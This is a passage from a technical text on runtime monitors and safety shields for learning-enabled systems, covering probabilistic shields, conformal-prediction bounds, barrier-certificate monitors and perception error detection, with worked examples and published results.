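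Tracking everything the controller might have been meant to do takes a lot of computation. For rules taken from a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection, the program needed 0.1 seconds for a set of rules with 12 states and 242 seconds for one with 18. After an hour, it had not finished another set with 17 states and more output signals. These times are from a 2015 prototype on a laptop, but the exponential growth comes from the method itself.

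### Early experiments with learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields for learning agents need less computation because they do not infer intentions. The team tested them in four simulated settings. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order without hitting walls or, in the larger world, another moving robot. In the second setting, a car learned to drive clockwise round a block without touching the walls. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and could surface early only if it had rescued a diver. The fourth setting was the water tank.

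None of the shielded agents broke a rule, and most learned faster than the unshielded ones. In the smaller grid world, an unshielded agent given heavy penalties for unsafe actions never reached the best score. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield made no difference to the score. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took two seconds or less to generate.

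These results showed that shielding does not have to slow learning, but the shields had unusually good information. The grid-world shields used an exact model. In *Seaquest*, the agent's only input was the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A robot's shield has to get such values from sensors.

### When the worst case rules out everything

A shield that guards against every possible behaviour can leave the system with no allowed actions. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flying near a building in a south-westerly wind. In the cells beside the building, a gust can push the drone into the wall whatever the drone does, so the shield marks those cells as dangerous. It then marks the next cells out, and the ones beyond those, because three gusts in a row would carry the drone into the wall. If a gust diverts one move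 in twenty, as in one of their simulations, three in a row happen about once in 8,000 attempts, but the worst-case shield treats them as certain.

At a road junction, the winning region may be empty, in which case no shield exists. If the rule is "never be in a collision" and the model allows other drivers to do anything, even waiting is unsafe, because another driver can hit a stationary car. The engineer can then weaken the rule, exclude some of the other drivers' behaviour from the model, or add probabilities to it.

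A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses an MDP to calculate the lowest achievable risk of each action. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking the action, assuming every later choice is the safest one available.

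Suppose a car at a junction can wait, creep forward or go. After creeping, there is a 90% chance that the road turns out to be clear, with a lowest achievable risk of 0.002 from then on, and a 10% chance that a vehicle appears, with a risk of 0.022. The risk of creeping is therefore

0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.022 = 0.004.

Let the same kind of calculation give 0.001 for waiting and 0.02 for going. All these figures are illustrative.

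Engineers normally calculate such risks over a limited number of steps, because over unlimited time even a very rare accident becomes almost certain, and every action would look equally bad.

### A relative limit on risk

Jansen and colleagues' shield compares each action with the safest one. For a number δ between 0 and 1, it allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action).

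At the junction, the highest risk allowed is therefore 0.001 ÷ δ, and a higher δ makes the shield stricter.

| δ | Highest risk allowed | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | Wait |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | Wait, creep |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | Wait, creep |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | Wait, creep, go |
| 0 | No limit | Wait, creep, go |

Under the same paper's definition, δ = 0.005 allows any risk up to 0.2, so the car could go. The introduction suggests a stricter limit, because it describes the shield as blocking an action that raises the probability of a violation "by more than a threshold δ". An engineer who took δ as a limit on the increase in risk would expect 0.005 to allow creeping, which adds 0.003, but block going, which adds 0.019.

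The relative rule always leaves at least one action because the safest one passes by definition, whereas an absolute limit can block every action. But the relative rule can be strict when there is little danger and lax when there is a lot. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks an alternative with a risk of one in a million. If the safest action has a risk of 0.3, δ = 0.25 allows every action, even one that is certain to end in a crash.

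A strict shield can also keep the car at the junction indefinitely, since waiting may be the safest choice at every step. Jansen and colleagues therefore lower δ when the agent stops making progress and restore it afterwards. If the car began at δ = 0.5, lowering it to 0.25 would let the car creep forward. Human drivers also take more risks when they have waited too long.

### Pac-Man, forklifts and drones

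Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated how ghosts move by watching them in small mazes and calculated risks ten steps ahead. The table gives the share of 300 training games that the agent won.

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
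| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

A game ended when the agent had collected every dot or a ghost had caught it. Ghosts caught the shielded agent in 16% of games in the easiest maze and practically all games in the hardest. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded. The shield still raised the score in every maze because the agent survived longer.

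Results were similar in a simulated warehouse. The researchers shielded a forklift's decisions only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. The share of successful runs rose from 16% with no shield to 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight added little, which suggests that engineers can save a lot of computation by shielding only the critical places.

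In Könighofer and colleagues' drone simulation, the shield instead used an absolute limit, treating an action as safe if its lowest achievable risk over 20 steps was at most ε. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, keeping slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. With ε = 0, it took a long way around and earned less reward. The drone also learned faster with ε at 0.03 or 0.05 than with ε = 0 or no shield.

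Model size remains a serious limit. The full model of one *Pac-Man* maze had about 10⁵⁰ states. The researchers reduced this to 10¹² by leaving out the dots, which do not affect safety, and then examined the model in pieces of about a million states. The largest maze took six hours on one processor core. By 2025, according to Könighofer and colleagues, the best methods could handle billions of states. But a billion states would allow fewer than six levels for each of a drone's 12 variables.

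### Acceptable steps, unacceptable total

A limit on each decision does not limit the risk of the whole mission. Könighofer and colleagues give a four-step example in which action A is harmless, action B has a 10% chance of disaster each time, and the total risk must not exceed 10%. Their kind of shield allows B at every step, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that always takes B therefore has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

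The shield could instead remember past risks and allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues regard this as hard to compute and conservative, since it restricts the agent because of dangers it has already survived. But a manufacturer with a limit on accidents per mission needs this restriction. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states outright that shields using the relative rule "do not guarantee any safety".

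The same paper proves that no shield for probabilistic safety can be both safe and maximally permissive. For example, suppose a robot is randomly assigned to a left or right corridor with equal probability, each corridor has a shortcut with a 10% risk, and the total risk must not exceed 5%. A robot that would take the shortcut in only one of the corridors has a total risk of 5%, which is acceptable, but a robot that would take the shortcut in whichever corridor it entered has a risk of 10%, which is not. The shield sees only the corridor that the robot has entered. If it allows both shortcuts, it permits the unacceptable robot, and if it forbids one, it rules out the acceptable robot that would take only that one.

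*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shield that guarantees the total risk stays below a set limit, provided the safety-relevant probabilities are known. The shield has to work with more states and actions than the original problem has, which may slow learning.

### When the monitor cannot see the state

So far the shield has known exactly which state the system is in. Now suppose a parked van blocks the view at the junction. There is a 10% chance that a vehicle is approaching, and the car's sensor misses an approaching vehicle 20% of the time but never reports one that is not there. If the sensor reports nothing, the chance that a vehicle is approaching is

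(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

If pulling out in front of a vehicle causes a collision half the time, the risk of going is about 1.1%.

This calculation needs a probability for every uncertain event. Suppose the 10% applies only when a traffic light up the road is red, the figure is 30% when the light is green, and nobody knows how likely each colour is. With a green light, the chance of a hidden vehicle is 7.9% and the risk of going is 3.9%. A cautious monitor has to keep track of both possibilities and use the higher risk. If the light can change before each reading, there are four possible sequences of colours after two readings and about a million after 20.

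Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) study this mixture of known and unknown odds in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*. A monitor could track a single probability distribution if the model had all the odds, or a list of possible states if it had none, but with a mixture it must track many distributions. It can save some work by treating the distributions as points in space and discarding any that is a blend of others, because a blend is never riskier than the riskiest distribution in it. Junges and colleagues found that this made their monitor faster in practice, but the memory it needed could still grow exponentially.

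Their alternative uses model checking to calculate the highest risk consistent with the observations so far, instead of carrying the distributions forward. This is tractable, and their prototypes worked on a range of benchmarks. However, the observations accumulate, so a monitor on a long mission would presumably have to discard old ones.

Estimating the present risk is also easier than choosing a safe action. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding the best policy when the state is hidden is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. A practical shield may therefore block some safe actions.

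### When the probabilities are wrong

The main objection to probabilistic shields is that someone has to supply the probabilities. Jansen and colleagues estimated theirs by counting how often each ghost made each move, assuming that a ghost's behaviour depends on the agent's rough direction and distance. Collecting such counts for real drivers is harder. A relative limit also can't reveal errors that scale every risk equally. If the model underestimates every risk at the junction by a factor of three, the ratios stay the same and the shield allows the same actions, although each is three times as dangerous as the engineer believes.

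A monitor can account for this uncertainty by using a confidence interval instead of a single estimate. Suppose four of 1,000 simulated attempts at creeping ended in a collision. The best estimate of the risk is 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.010. With an absolute limit of 0.005, a shield that uses the best estimate allows creeping, but one that uses the top of the interval blocks it. At the same collision rate, it would take nearly 20,000 attempts to bring the top of the interval below the limit. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a similarly conservative method for hidden states. Its monitor is designed to overestimate the risk, and it avoids the exponential growth because the calculation takes only polynomial time.

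A shield can also learn its model while the system runs. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes a shield that starts with no model and infers one from the agent's experience, so it can offer little protection from dangers the agent has not yet encountered. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model with intervals and sets an absolute limit on risk. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows only actions whose risk is close to the lowest available, which avoids deadlock.

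*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the strongest claim. Its shield keeps the true system's risk within the required limit, with a stated level of confidence, during and after learning, and permits every policy that is safe under the learned model. This seems compatible with the impossibility result because the shield restricts the agent's whole policy, including the probability of each action, rather than just listing allowed actions.

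An engineer can also set a stricter limit than required. If the requirement is 0.005 and the shield uses 0.0025, the model can underestimate a risk by a factor of two without causing a violation. At the junction, the stricter limit would block creeping, which is the car's only cautious way forward, and leave the car waiting.

All these methods handle wrong numbers in a model more easily than events the model leaves out. If the junction model contains no cyclists, more data about cars will narrow the intervals and raise the stated confidence, but the shield will still calculate the risk of going as if the cycle lane were empty.

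## How can a monitor predict a violation before it happens?

A shield checks the next action using a model of its possible consequences. Engineers often have only recordings of earlier runs instead of such a model, and a dangerous situation may take several seconds to develop. In these cases, the monitor has to forecast the system's behavior and raise an alarm while an intervention can still help.

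A monitor usually has to act before a violation occurs, because a moving machine needs room to stop. Suppose a warehouse robot must stay at least 2 metres from a forklift. If the monitor triggers the brakes only when the gap falls to 2 metres, the robot will break the rule before it stops.

Ordinary runtime verification has the same weakness. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) explains that it gives a verdict only when every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the requirement or every one would violate it. For a rule like "always stay 2 metres away", a monitor with no model of the robot's motion can report a violation only after it has happened.

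### Every possible future or the likely one

Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could reach within a given time. For example, a robot might be 8 metres from a forklift and moving towards it at 1 m/s. The robot can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², and the forklift can approach at up to 2 m/s. Together they can close at most 3.5 metres in one second and 8 metres in two, so the smallest possible gap is 4.5 metres after one second and zero after two. A monitor that predicts two seconds ahead therefore raises an alarm.

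Like the calculation for the robot and the wall, this covers anything the decision layer or the forklift driver might do within those limits. But the set of reachable states grows quickly, so with these figures the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the two machines came within 10 metres of each other, which in a busy warehouse could be most of the time.

The alternative is to predict the likely course from data. A predictor trained on recorded runs may have learned that forklifts usually turn off at the end of the aisle, and so forecast a smallest gap of 3.0 metres. This forecast is far less cautious, but it can be wrong, and it guarantees nothing until someone measures its typical error. Reachability analysis seems better for the last second or so before a collision, and learned prediction for longer horizons, where almost everything is reachable.

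### A monitor learned from simulated crashes

The simplest learned predictor outputs yes or no. In *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, a bachelor's thesis from Radboud University, Cluitmans (2025) trained such monitors to predict whether a simulated car would hit a parked one a second later. Each monitor was a decision tree, a branching series of questions about measurements, in this case two distances, two closing speeds and the steering angle over the last five time steps. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked.

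In the first scenario, the monitor also received information about whether the two cars were in the same lane, which by design determined whether they would crash. In the second, the monitor did not receive this information, and the car could drift between lanes. In the third, the car pulled out from behind the parked car.

| Scenario | Collisions without monitor | Collisions with monitor | Runs with an alarm |
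|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane known | 27.4% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Lane unknown | 38.4% | 2.5% | 40.2% |
| Pulling out | 35.5% | 5.4% | 74.1% |

The second monitor prevented most collisions with few needless alarms. The third raised alarms in about twice as many runs as would have ended in a collision, so at least half of its alarms were false. Every remaining collision happened in a run where the monitor had not given a full second's warning, which suggests that braking worked whenever the alarm came in time. These figures may overstate the monitors' performance, because Cluitmans measured them on the same simulated runs he had used to train the first version of each monitor.

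A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close the car came to a collision, and the training procedure sets no limit on how often the answer is wrong.

### Measuring how nearly a requirement fails

Signal temporal logic (STL) gives a precise way to write a requirement and a measure of how well a run meets it. A formula combines conditions on measured quantities with operators for time. G means "always" and F means "eventually", as in the CTL formulas used for SMOF, but here they refer to a single run and have a time interval attached. The forklift rule for the next two seconds is

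G[0,2] (gap ≥ 2).

The robustness of a formula is the signed amount by which a run meets or misses it. Suppose the predictor forecasts gaps of 5.0, 4.1, 3.4, 3.0 and 3.3 metres at half-second intervals. These exceed the required 2 metres by 3.0, 2.1, 1.4, 1.0 and 1.3. "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is +1.0. If the gap fell to 1.7 metres at any of these moments, the robustness would be −0.3. "Eventually" takes the largest margin, because the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values.

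Engineers can nest these operators. For example, Lindemann and colleagues require that whenever a simulated car strays too far from the centre of its lane, it returns within five seconds and then stays close for another five. The time intervals also determine how far ahead the predictor must look. If a formula combines distance with speed, taking the smaller value may mean comparing metres with metres per second, so the engineer has to choose sensible scales.

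### Turning past errors into a bound

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one. In Lindemann and colleagues' direct method, with 199 calibration runs and a 5% error level, the steps are as follows:

1. Engineers record runs of the system, train a predictor on some of them and keep 199 others for calibration.
2. They show the predictor each calibration run up to a fixed moment and let it forecast the rest. They then subtract the actual smallest gap from the predicted one, so a positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
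3. They sort the 199 errors and take the 190th smallest, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190. Suppose this error is 1.2 metres.
4. In operation, the monitor subtracts 1.2 metres from its forecast. If the predicted smallest gap is 3.0 metres, the bound is 1.8 metres. The requirement is 2 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm.

In terms of robustness, the forecast is +1.0 and the bound is −0.2.

If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the errors are ranked together. The chance that it is no larger than the 190th smallest calibration error is therefore at least 190 in 200, or 95%, which is why the bound uses that error. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, the method gives no finite bound at the 5% level.

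This reasoning works for any predictor, including a neural network whose inner workings are unknown. A poor predictor makes the bound wider but still valid. However, the calibration runs and the new run must be independent and come from the same distribution.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% applies to the whole procedure of drawing 199 calibration runs and then one new run. If engineers repeated this procedure many times, the forecast for the new run would be too optimistic by more than the bound in at most 5% of repetitions.

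The 95% guarantee covers all runs together, so more than 5% of the runs in which the monitor raises no alarm may still end in a violation. Out of 1,000 new runs, about 50 may have errors larger than the bound, and in the worst case all 50 are violations that the monitor missed. Those 50 would be about 6% of the runs without an alarm if there were 900 such runs, and 25% if there were only 200.

The figure is also an average over situations. Suppose 90% of runs take place in open aisles and 10% at junctions. The error exceeds the bound in 1% of the aisle runs and 41% of the junction runs. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so the guarantee holds even though the monitor is unreliable at junctions.

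A set of calibration runs can also be unrepresentative. With 199 runs, the true figure for a given set usually lies between 92% and 98%, and more runs narrow this range.

### Tests on an aircraft and a car

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 in a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The aircraft had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 1,520 runs to train a neural network to forecast its altitude, and 5,680 to calibrate a bound on the forecast error. The error stayed within the bound in 96 of 100 test runs, and none of the runs that the monitor passed violated the requirement.

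They also tried an indirect method, which bounds the forecast at each of the 200 time steps and then calculates the worst robustness within those bounds. This shows which part of a requirement is at risk of being violated, which could help the system choose a new plan. But the 5% error allowance is split across all 200 steps, leaving only 0.025% for each, so the method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the bound at each step was the largest error in the set, which made the monitor more cautious than with the direct method.

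The simulated car had two neural-network lane-keeping controllers, with random noise added to their commands. Because the CARLA simulator runs in real time, the researchers had only 200 calibration runs for each controller and used only the direct method. The error stayed within the bound in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs, depending on the controller and the requirement. These results are consistent with the guaranteed 95%, since chance alone could easily produce a 92. Across all 400 checks, the monitor raised no alarm in four runs that went on to violate the requirement. The 95% guarantee does not limit false alarms, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would satisfy it.

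### When the controller has several plausible futures

A single forecast can be misleading when the controller is non-deterministic. If a robot turns left half the time and right half the time, a predictor trained to minimise average squared error may forecast that the robot will go straight, which it never does.

A rare dangerous choice is worse, because the monitor can miss every dangerous run while its 95% guarantee still holds. For example, the robot might normally pass the forklift with 4 metres to spare but sometimes cut in front of it and leave only 1 metre. Nothing beforehand reveals which it will do, and the predictor always forecasts 4 metres. If the robot cuts in on 4% of runs, about 8 of the 199 calibration errors are 3 metres. The 190th smallest is then an ordinary error, perhaps 0.3 metres, so the bound is 3.7 metres and the monitor raises no alarm. If the robot cuts in on 10%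 of runs, about 20 errors are 3 metres, so the bound drops to 1 metre and the monitor raises an alarm on every run.

Lindemann and colleagues' experiment with the car shows some sign of this widening. For one requirement, the bounds were tighter with the controller that let the car's position in the lane vary less, and the researchers suggest that the car's path may have been easier to predict.

A lower error level would catch the 4% case, but the monitor would raise an alarm on every run. A shorter horizon narrows the range of possible futures but leaves less time to act. The predictor could instead forecast one path for each plausible choice, and the monitor could check the worst one, but this again causes more false alarms. If the decision layer has already chosen, the monitor could read its plan. That removes much of the uncertainty, but makes the monitor rely on the component it is supposed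 to check.

Another remedy is to vary the width of the bound. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that divides each error by a second model's estimate of its size. The bound can then be narrow in open aisles and wide at junctions. Engineers have to train the second model, and the 95% coverage is still an average over all situations.

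### When the calibration data no longer fit

Conformal prediction also fails if new runs come from a different distribution. Zhao and colleagues extend it to limited shifts. One measure of the shift is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the old and new distributions. If this distance is at most ε, the engineer can keep the original guarantee by reducing the error level used in the calculation by ε. The table shows the effect on a 5% guarantee.

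| Largest allowed shift, ε | Error level used | Place among 199 errors | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 190th | 19 |
| 2% | 3% | 194th | 33 |
| 4% | 1% | 198th | 99 |
| 4.9% | 0.1% | No finite bound | 999 |
| 5% or more | None | No finite bound | No number is enough |

For a forecast of 3.0 metres, the guaranteed gap falls from 1.8 metres to 1.5 metres if the 194th smallest error is 1.5 metres, and then to 0.8 metres if the 198th is 2.2 metres.

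Even changes that look small can use up the whole allowance. In one test, Zhao and colleagues added random noise to an F-16's altitude and raised its standard deviation from 3 feet in calibration to 3.5 feet in operation. The original direct method fell short of its 80% target, while the extended method reached it with an allowance of 14.2%. That allowance would have made a 95% guarantee impossible. In another test, they moved a robot arm's box pickup area one centimetre along each axis, which makes the total variation distance between the old and new starting positions almost 10%, although the shift in the prediction errors can be smaller.

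The extension also requires a value for ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it for the robot arm by comparing 800 runs from each condition. An engineer with that many runs from the new conditions could recalibrate instead, so the extension is mainly useful when such runs are scarce and ε is therefore partly a guess.

Retraining the decision layer can cause a much larger shift. If the new version behaves differently in 10% of runs, the distance can reach 10%, and no finite bound is possible at the 5% level. The fine-tuned versions of X-Mobility, which no longer stopped at blocked gaps, would have needed fresh calibration runs. So would a rented model that its provider had replaced without notice. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs may reveal some shifts, but they do not provide a new bound.

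The monitor's interventions also change the data. Calibration runs recorded without the monitor still represent monitored runs until the first alarm. After the monitor brakes and returns control, the robot may be stopped in the middle of an aisle, a state that rarely appears in those runs. Engineers can record new runs with the monitor on, but when an intervention succeeds, they can't tell whether a violation would have occurred without it.

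Cluitmans had this problem when he retrained his decision trees on runs with an active monitor. When a correct alarm made the car brake in time, no collision followed, so under his labelling rule the alarm counted as false. He could not check whether an alarm was correct by repeating the run without the monitor, because braking changed the random numbers that determined later events. A simulator that can restore an exact state and its random numbers would make this check possible. On a real machine, engineers would need some runs in which the monitor records its alarms without acting on them, which is safe only where a violation does no harm.

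### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Lindemann and colleagues made one forecast per run, at a fixed moment. A working monitor checks again and again, and each check is another chance of error. If a test has a 5% false alarm rate and a monitor applies it to 20 independent sets of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Successive checks in one run share much of their data, so the chance still rises, but usually more slowly. The chance of missing a violation with conformal prediction rises in the same way. Engineers could divide the 5% among 20 forecasts, but they would then need at least 399 calibration runs, and the bounds would be wider.

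*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that avoids this problem because it remains valid however often the monitor checks. The test applies to a barrier certificate, which is related to the barrier functions used in safety filters. This is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold and B starts at 0.05, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%. When B is a neural network, the third condition may fail because the training data missed something or the machine has changed, so the monitor tests for evidence of this failure.

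The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. A score starts at 1, and at each step the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (change in B),

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the monitor observes the change. For example, if the score is 4, λ is 5 and B rises from 0.10 to 0.14, the new score is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8. If B falls to 0.06 instead, the new score is 3.2. The monitor never sets λ above 1/B, so the score cannot become negative.

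As long as the certificate is valid, the score does not rise on average either, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm at a score of 20. The 5% limit covers the whole run because the inequality applies to the highest score in the run, not the score at a single check.

The largest permitted bet, λ = 1/B, makes the score equal to the current value of B divided by its starting value. If B starts at 0.02, the alarm sounds when B reaches 0.4. If B starts at 0.1, the alarm sounds only when B reaches 2, by which time the system may already be unsafe. Cao and colleagues therefore base λ on recent changes in B and stop betting when B has been falling, so that an early fall does not wipe out the score.

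This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed violations, the reverse of the conformal guarantee, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to only one run at a time. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5%, an engineer could allow 0.05% per run, but the score would then have to reach 2,000 before the monitor raised an alarm.

### Valid and invalid certificates

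Cao and colleagues first used simple mathematical systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. Two of these had valid certificates. With the standard threshold, the first had an alarm rate of at most 0.9% from any starting state, and the second had no alarms.

They then made the second system's certificate invalid by adding a disturbance from step 100 onwards. They also tested a third system, which had a learned controller and a learned certificate that was wrong from the start. Both tests used a patient threshold, which starts high and falls during the run. The monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of starting states in each system. With the bet λ = 1/B, it exceeded 5% for only 18% of starting states in the second system and 24% in the third.

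In the third system, 42.9% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%. In the disturbed second system, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but none would have become unsafe without intervention. The monitor tests whether a safety argument still holds, which is related to but different from predicting harm. These alarms were therefore correct about the certificate, although a factory manager would have counted every one as false.

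### Stopping a robot arm on an alarm

Cao and colleagues also tested the robot policy π0.5 in a simulator. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The simulated arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

The experiment used six injected faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal movement commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees. A fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone, in which small commands produced no movement. The other two pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. Each fault had 30 runs of up to 15 seconds. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and its brakes locked.

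| Fault | Unsafe runs without stopping | Unsafe runs with stopping | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° rotation | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 137° rotation | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 180° rotation | 24 | 5 | 25 |
| 90° rotation and dead zone | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 newtons | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 25 newtons | 20 | 7 | 24 |
| All (180 runs) | 83 | 19 | 137 |

Stopping the arm prevented 64 of the 83 unsafe runs, and the monitor added only 0.43 milliseconds to each step. At least 54 of the 137 alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace, including all 15 alarms with the weaker push. These stops reduced the number of completed tasks only from 12 to 10, because the faulty arm rarely succeeded even without the monitor.

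The researchers chose an impatient threshold, which starts low and rises, because they considered a missed exit serious. The nominal false alarm level was 10%, but with this threshold the theorem guarantees only that the rate is at most about 27%, though none of the 30 runs without a fault caused an alarm. There were 19 unsafe runs with the impatient threshold, 40 with the standard threshold, which keeps the 10% guarantee, and 65 with a patient threshold. Even the impatient threshold was too slow for some faults. In several runs the arm left the workspace in under two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. A separate hard limit on the arm's position would be sensible for such cases.

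The certificate took 134 values directly from the simulator, including the exact positions of the objects, just as the shield for *Seaquest* took its input from the simulator. On a real robot, errors in camera estimates of these values could make B rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

After collecting three extra runs, the researchers also corrected the commands to compensate for each fault. The arm then completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace only once. This worked because all six faults affected how the arm carried out its commands, in ways that a simple linear correction could largely undo. The experiment did not test cases where π0.5 itself chooses the wrong movement.

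## How can a monitor detect that a learned component is wrong?

Unlike the simulated robot arm, a real robot usually relies on a neural network to locate objects in camera images. If the network is wrong, even a perfect safety rule can fail. Engineers can add a monitor to check the network, but during operation the monitor has no correct answers to compare with the network's output. For example, when a pedestrian detector reports an empty road, the car has no separate record of whether people are there. The monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs.

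Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) survey the signs that researchers have tried using to detect errors in learned components in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, and explain why the simple rules used elsewhere in robotics are not enough. A monitor can compare a laser scanner's distance reading with the braking distance, but the scanner can't distinguish a pedestrian from another moving object. A camera image contains that information, but nobody can write a useful safety rule about raw pixel values.

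### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to perform worse on inputs that differ from their training data, so a monitor can look for such inputs and reject them. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. An input may differ because fog or a faulty sensor has degraded the image, or because familiar things look unusual, such as pedestrians in winter coats or an overturned truck. It may also contain something, such as a dog, that the network cannot label correctly because it never learned that category.

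A simple monitor of this kind measures general properties of the image. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, number of edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are), and rejects an image if any of the four values is extreme compared with the training images. If each test excludes the most extreme 1% of ordinary images, the four together can exclude up to 4%. At ten images a second, that could mean a false alarm every 2.5 seconds in good conditions.

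Such measurements detect fog better than they detect an overturned truck. An auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, is more likely to detect unusual content. After training on ordinary images, it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is large. But as Ferreira and colleagues point out, two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The pedestrian detector may therefore work on an image that the auto-encoder reconstructs badly, or fail on one that it reconstructs well.

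### Uncertainty in the network's output

Most classifiers already produce a number that a monitor can use as a measure of confidence. The softmax function converts the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With raw scores of 4 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "pedestrian", the softmax value for "car" is 0.94. But the conversion doesn't ensure that answers with a value of 0.94 are right 94% of the time, and networks often assign high values to wrong answers. A monitor that rejects answers with low values is easy to add and needs little computation, but it misses these errors.

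A monitor can also obtain several answers from the component and measure how much they differ. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers leave it on during operation and run the same image through the network repeatedly. If 20 runs place an obstacle between 19 and 21 metres away, the estimate is more trustworthy than if they place it between 5 and 40. Repeating the runs delays the result. At 30 milliseconds a run, 20 runs take 0.6 seconds, during which a car moving at 11 metres per second travels 6.6 metres.

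An ensemble instead uses several separately trained networks, which can run in parallel if the vehicle has enough computing power. It can still miss an error if all the networks make the same mistake. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the available approximations are either too slow for real-time use or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems, although they expect this could change soon. Conformal prediction, described earlier for forecasts, can also bound perception errors, again assuming that the calibration data match operating conditions.

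Engineers can also train a network to give no answer when it is uncertain. Training the network to answer and to monitor its own uncertainty together may improve performance, but any change to the monitor then requires retraining the whole network. It also prevents a separate safety team from developing the monitor independently.

### Activations inside the network

A network calculates its answer in layers, and each unit in a layer produces a number called an activation. A monitor can record the activations that accompany correct answers during training and raise an alarm when new ones fall outside the recorded range. Suppose that whenever the network correctly found a runway, one unit's activation was between 0.2 and 0.9 and another's was between 1.1 and 1.6. These two ranges form a box. If a new image produces activations of 0.5 and 2.3, the second is above its range, so the pair falls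 outside the box and the monitor rejects the detection.

Dario and colleagues use boxes like this on the last layer of their runway detector, which has many more than two dimensions. They build the boxes only from correct detections, so that activations from known errors don't count as normal. The method is fast and does not require retraining the network. Other monitors save memory by recording only whether each unit was on or off.

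The hard part is choosing which layer to monitor. Early layers contain details of the image, and later ones are closer to the network's interpretation. According to Ferreira and colleagues, different layers and methods work best on different datasets, and there are no settled guidelines for choosing. Engineers therefore have to choose by experiment, and probably have to do so again whenever they retrain the network.

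### Agreement over time and between sensors

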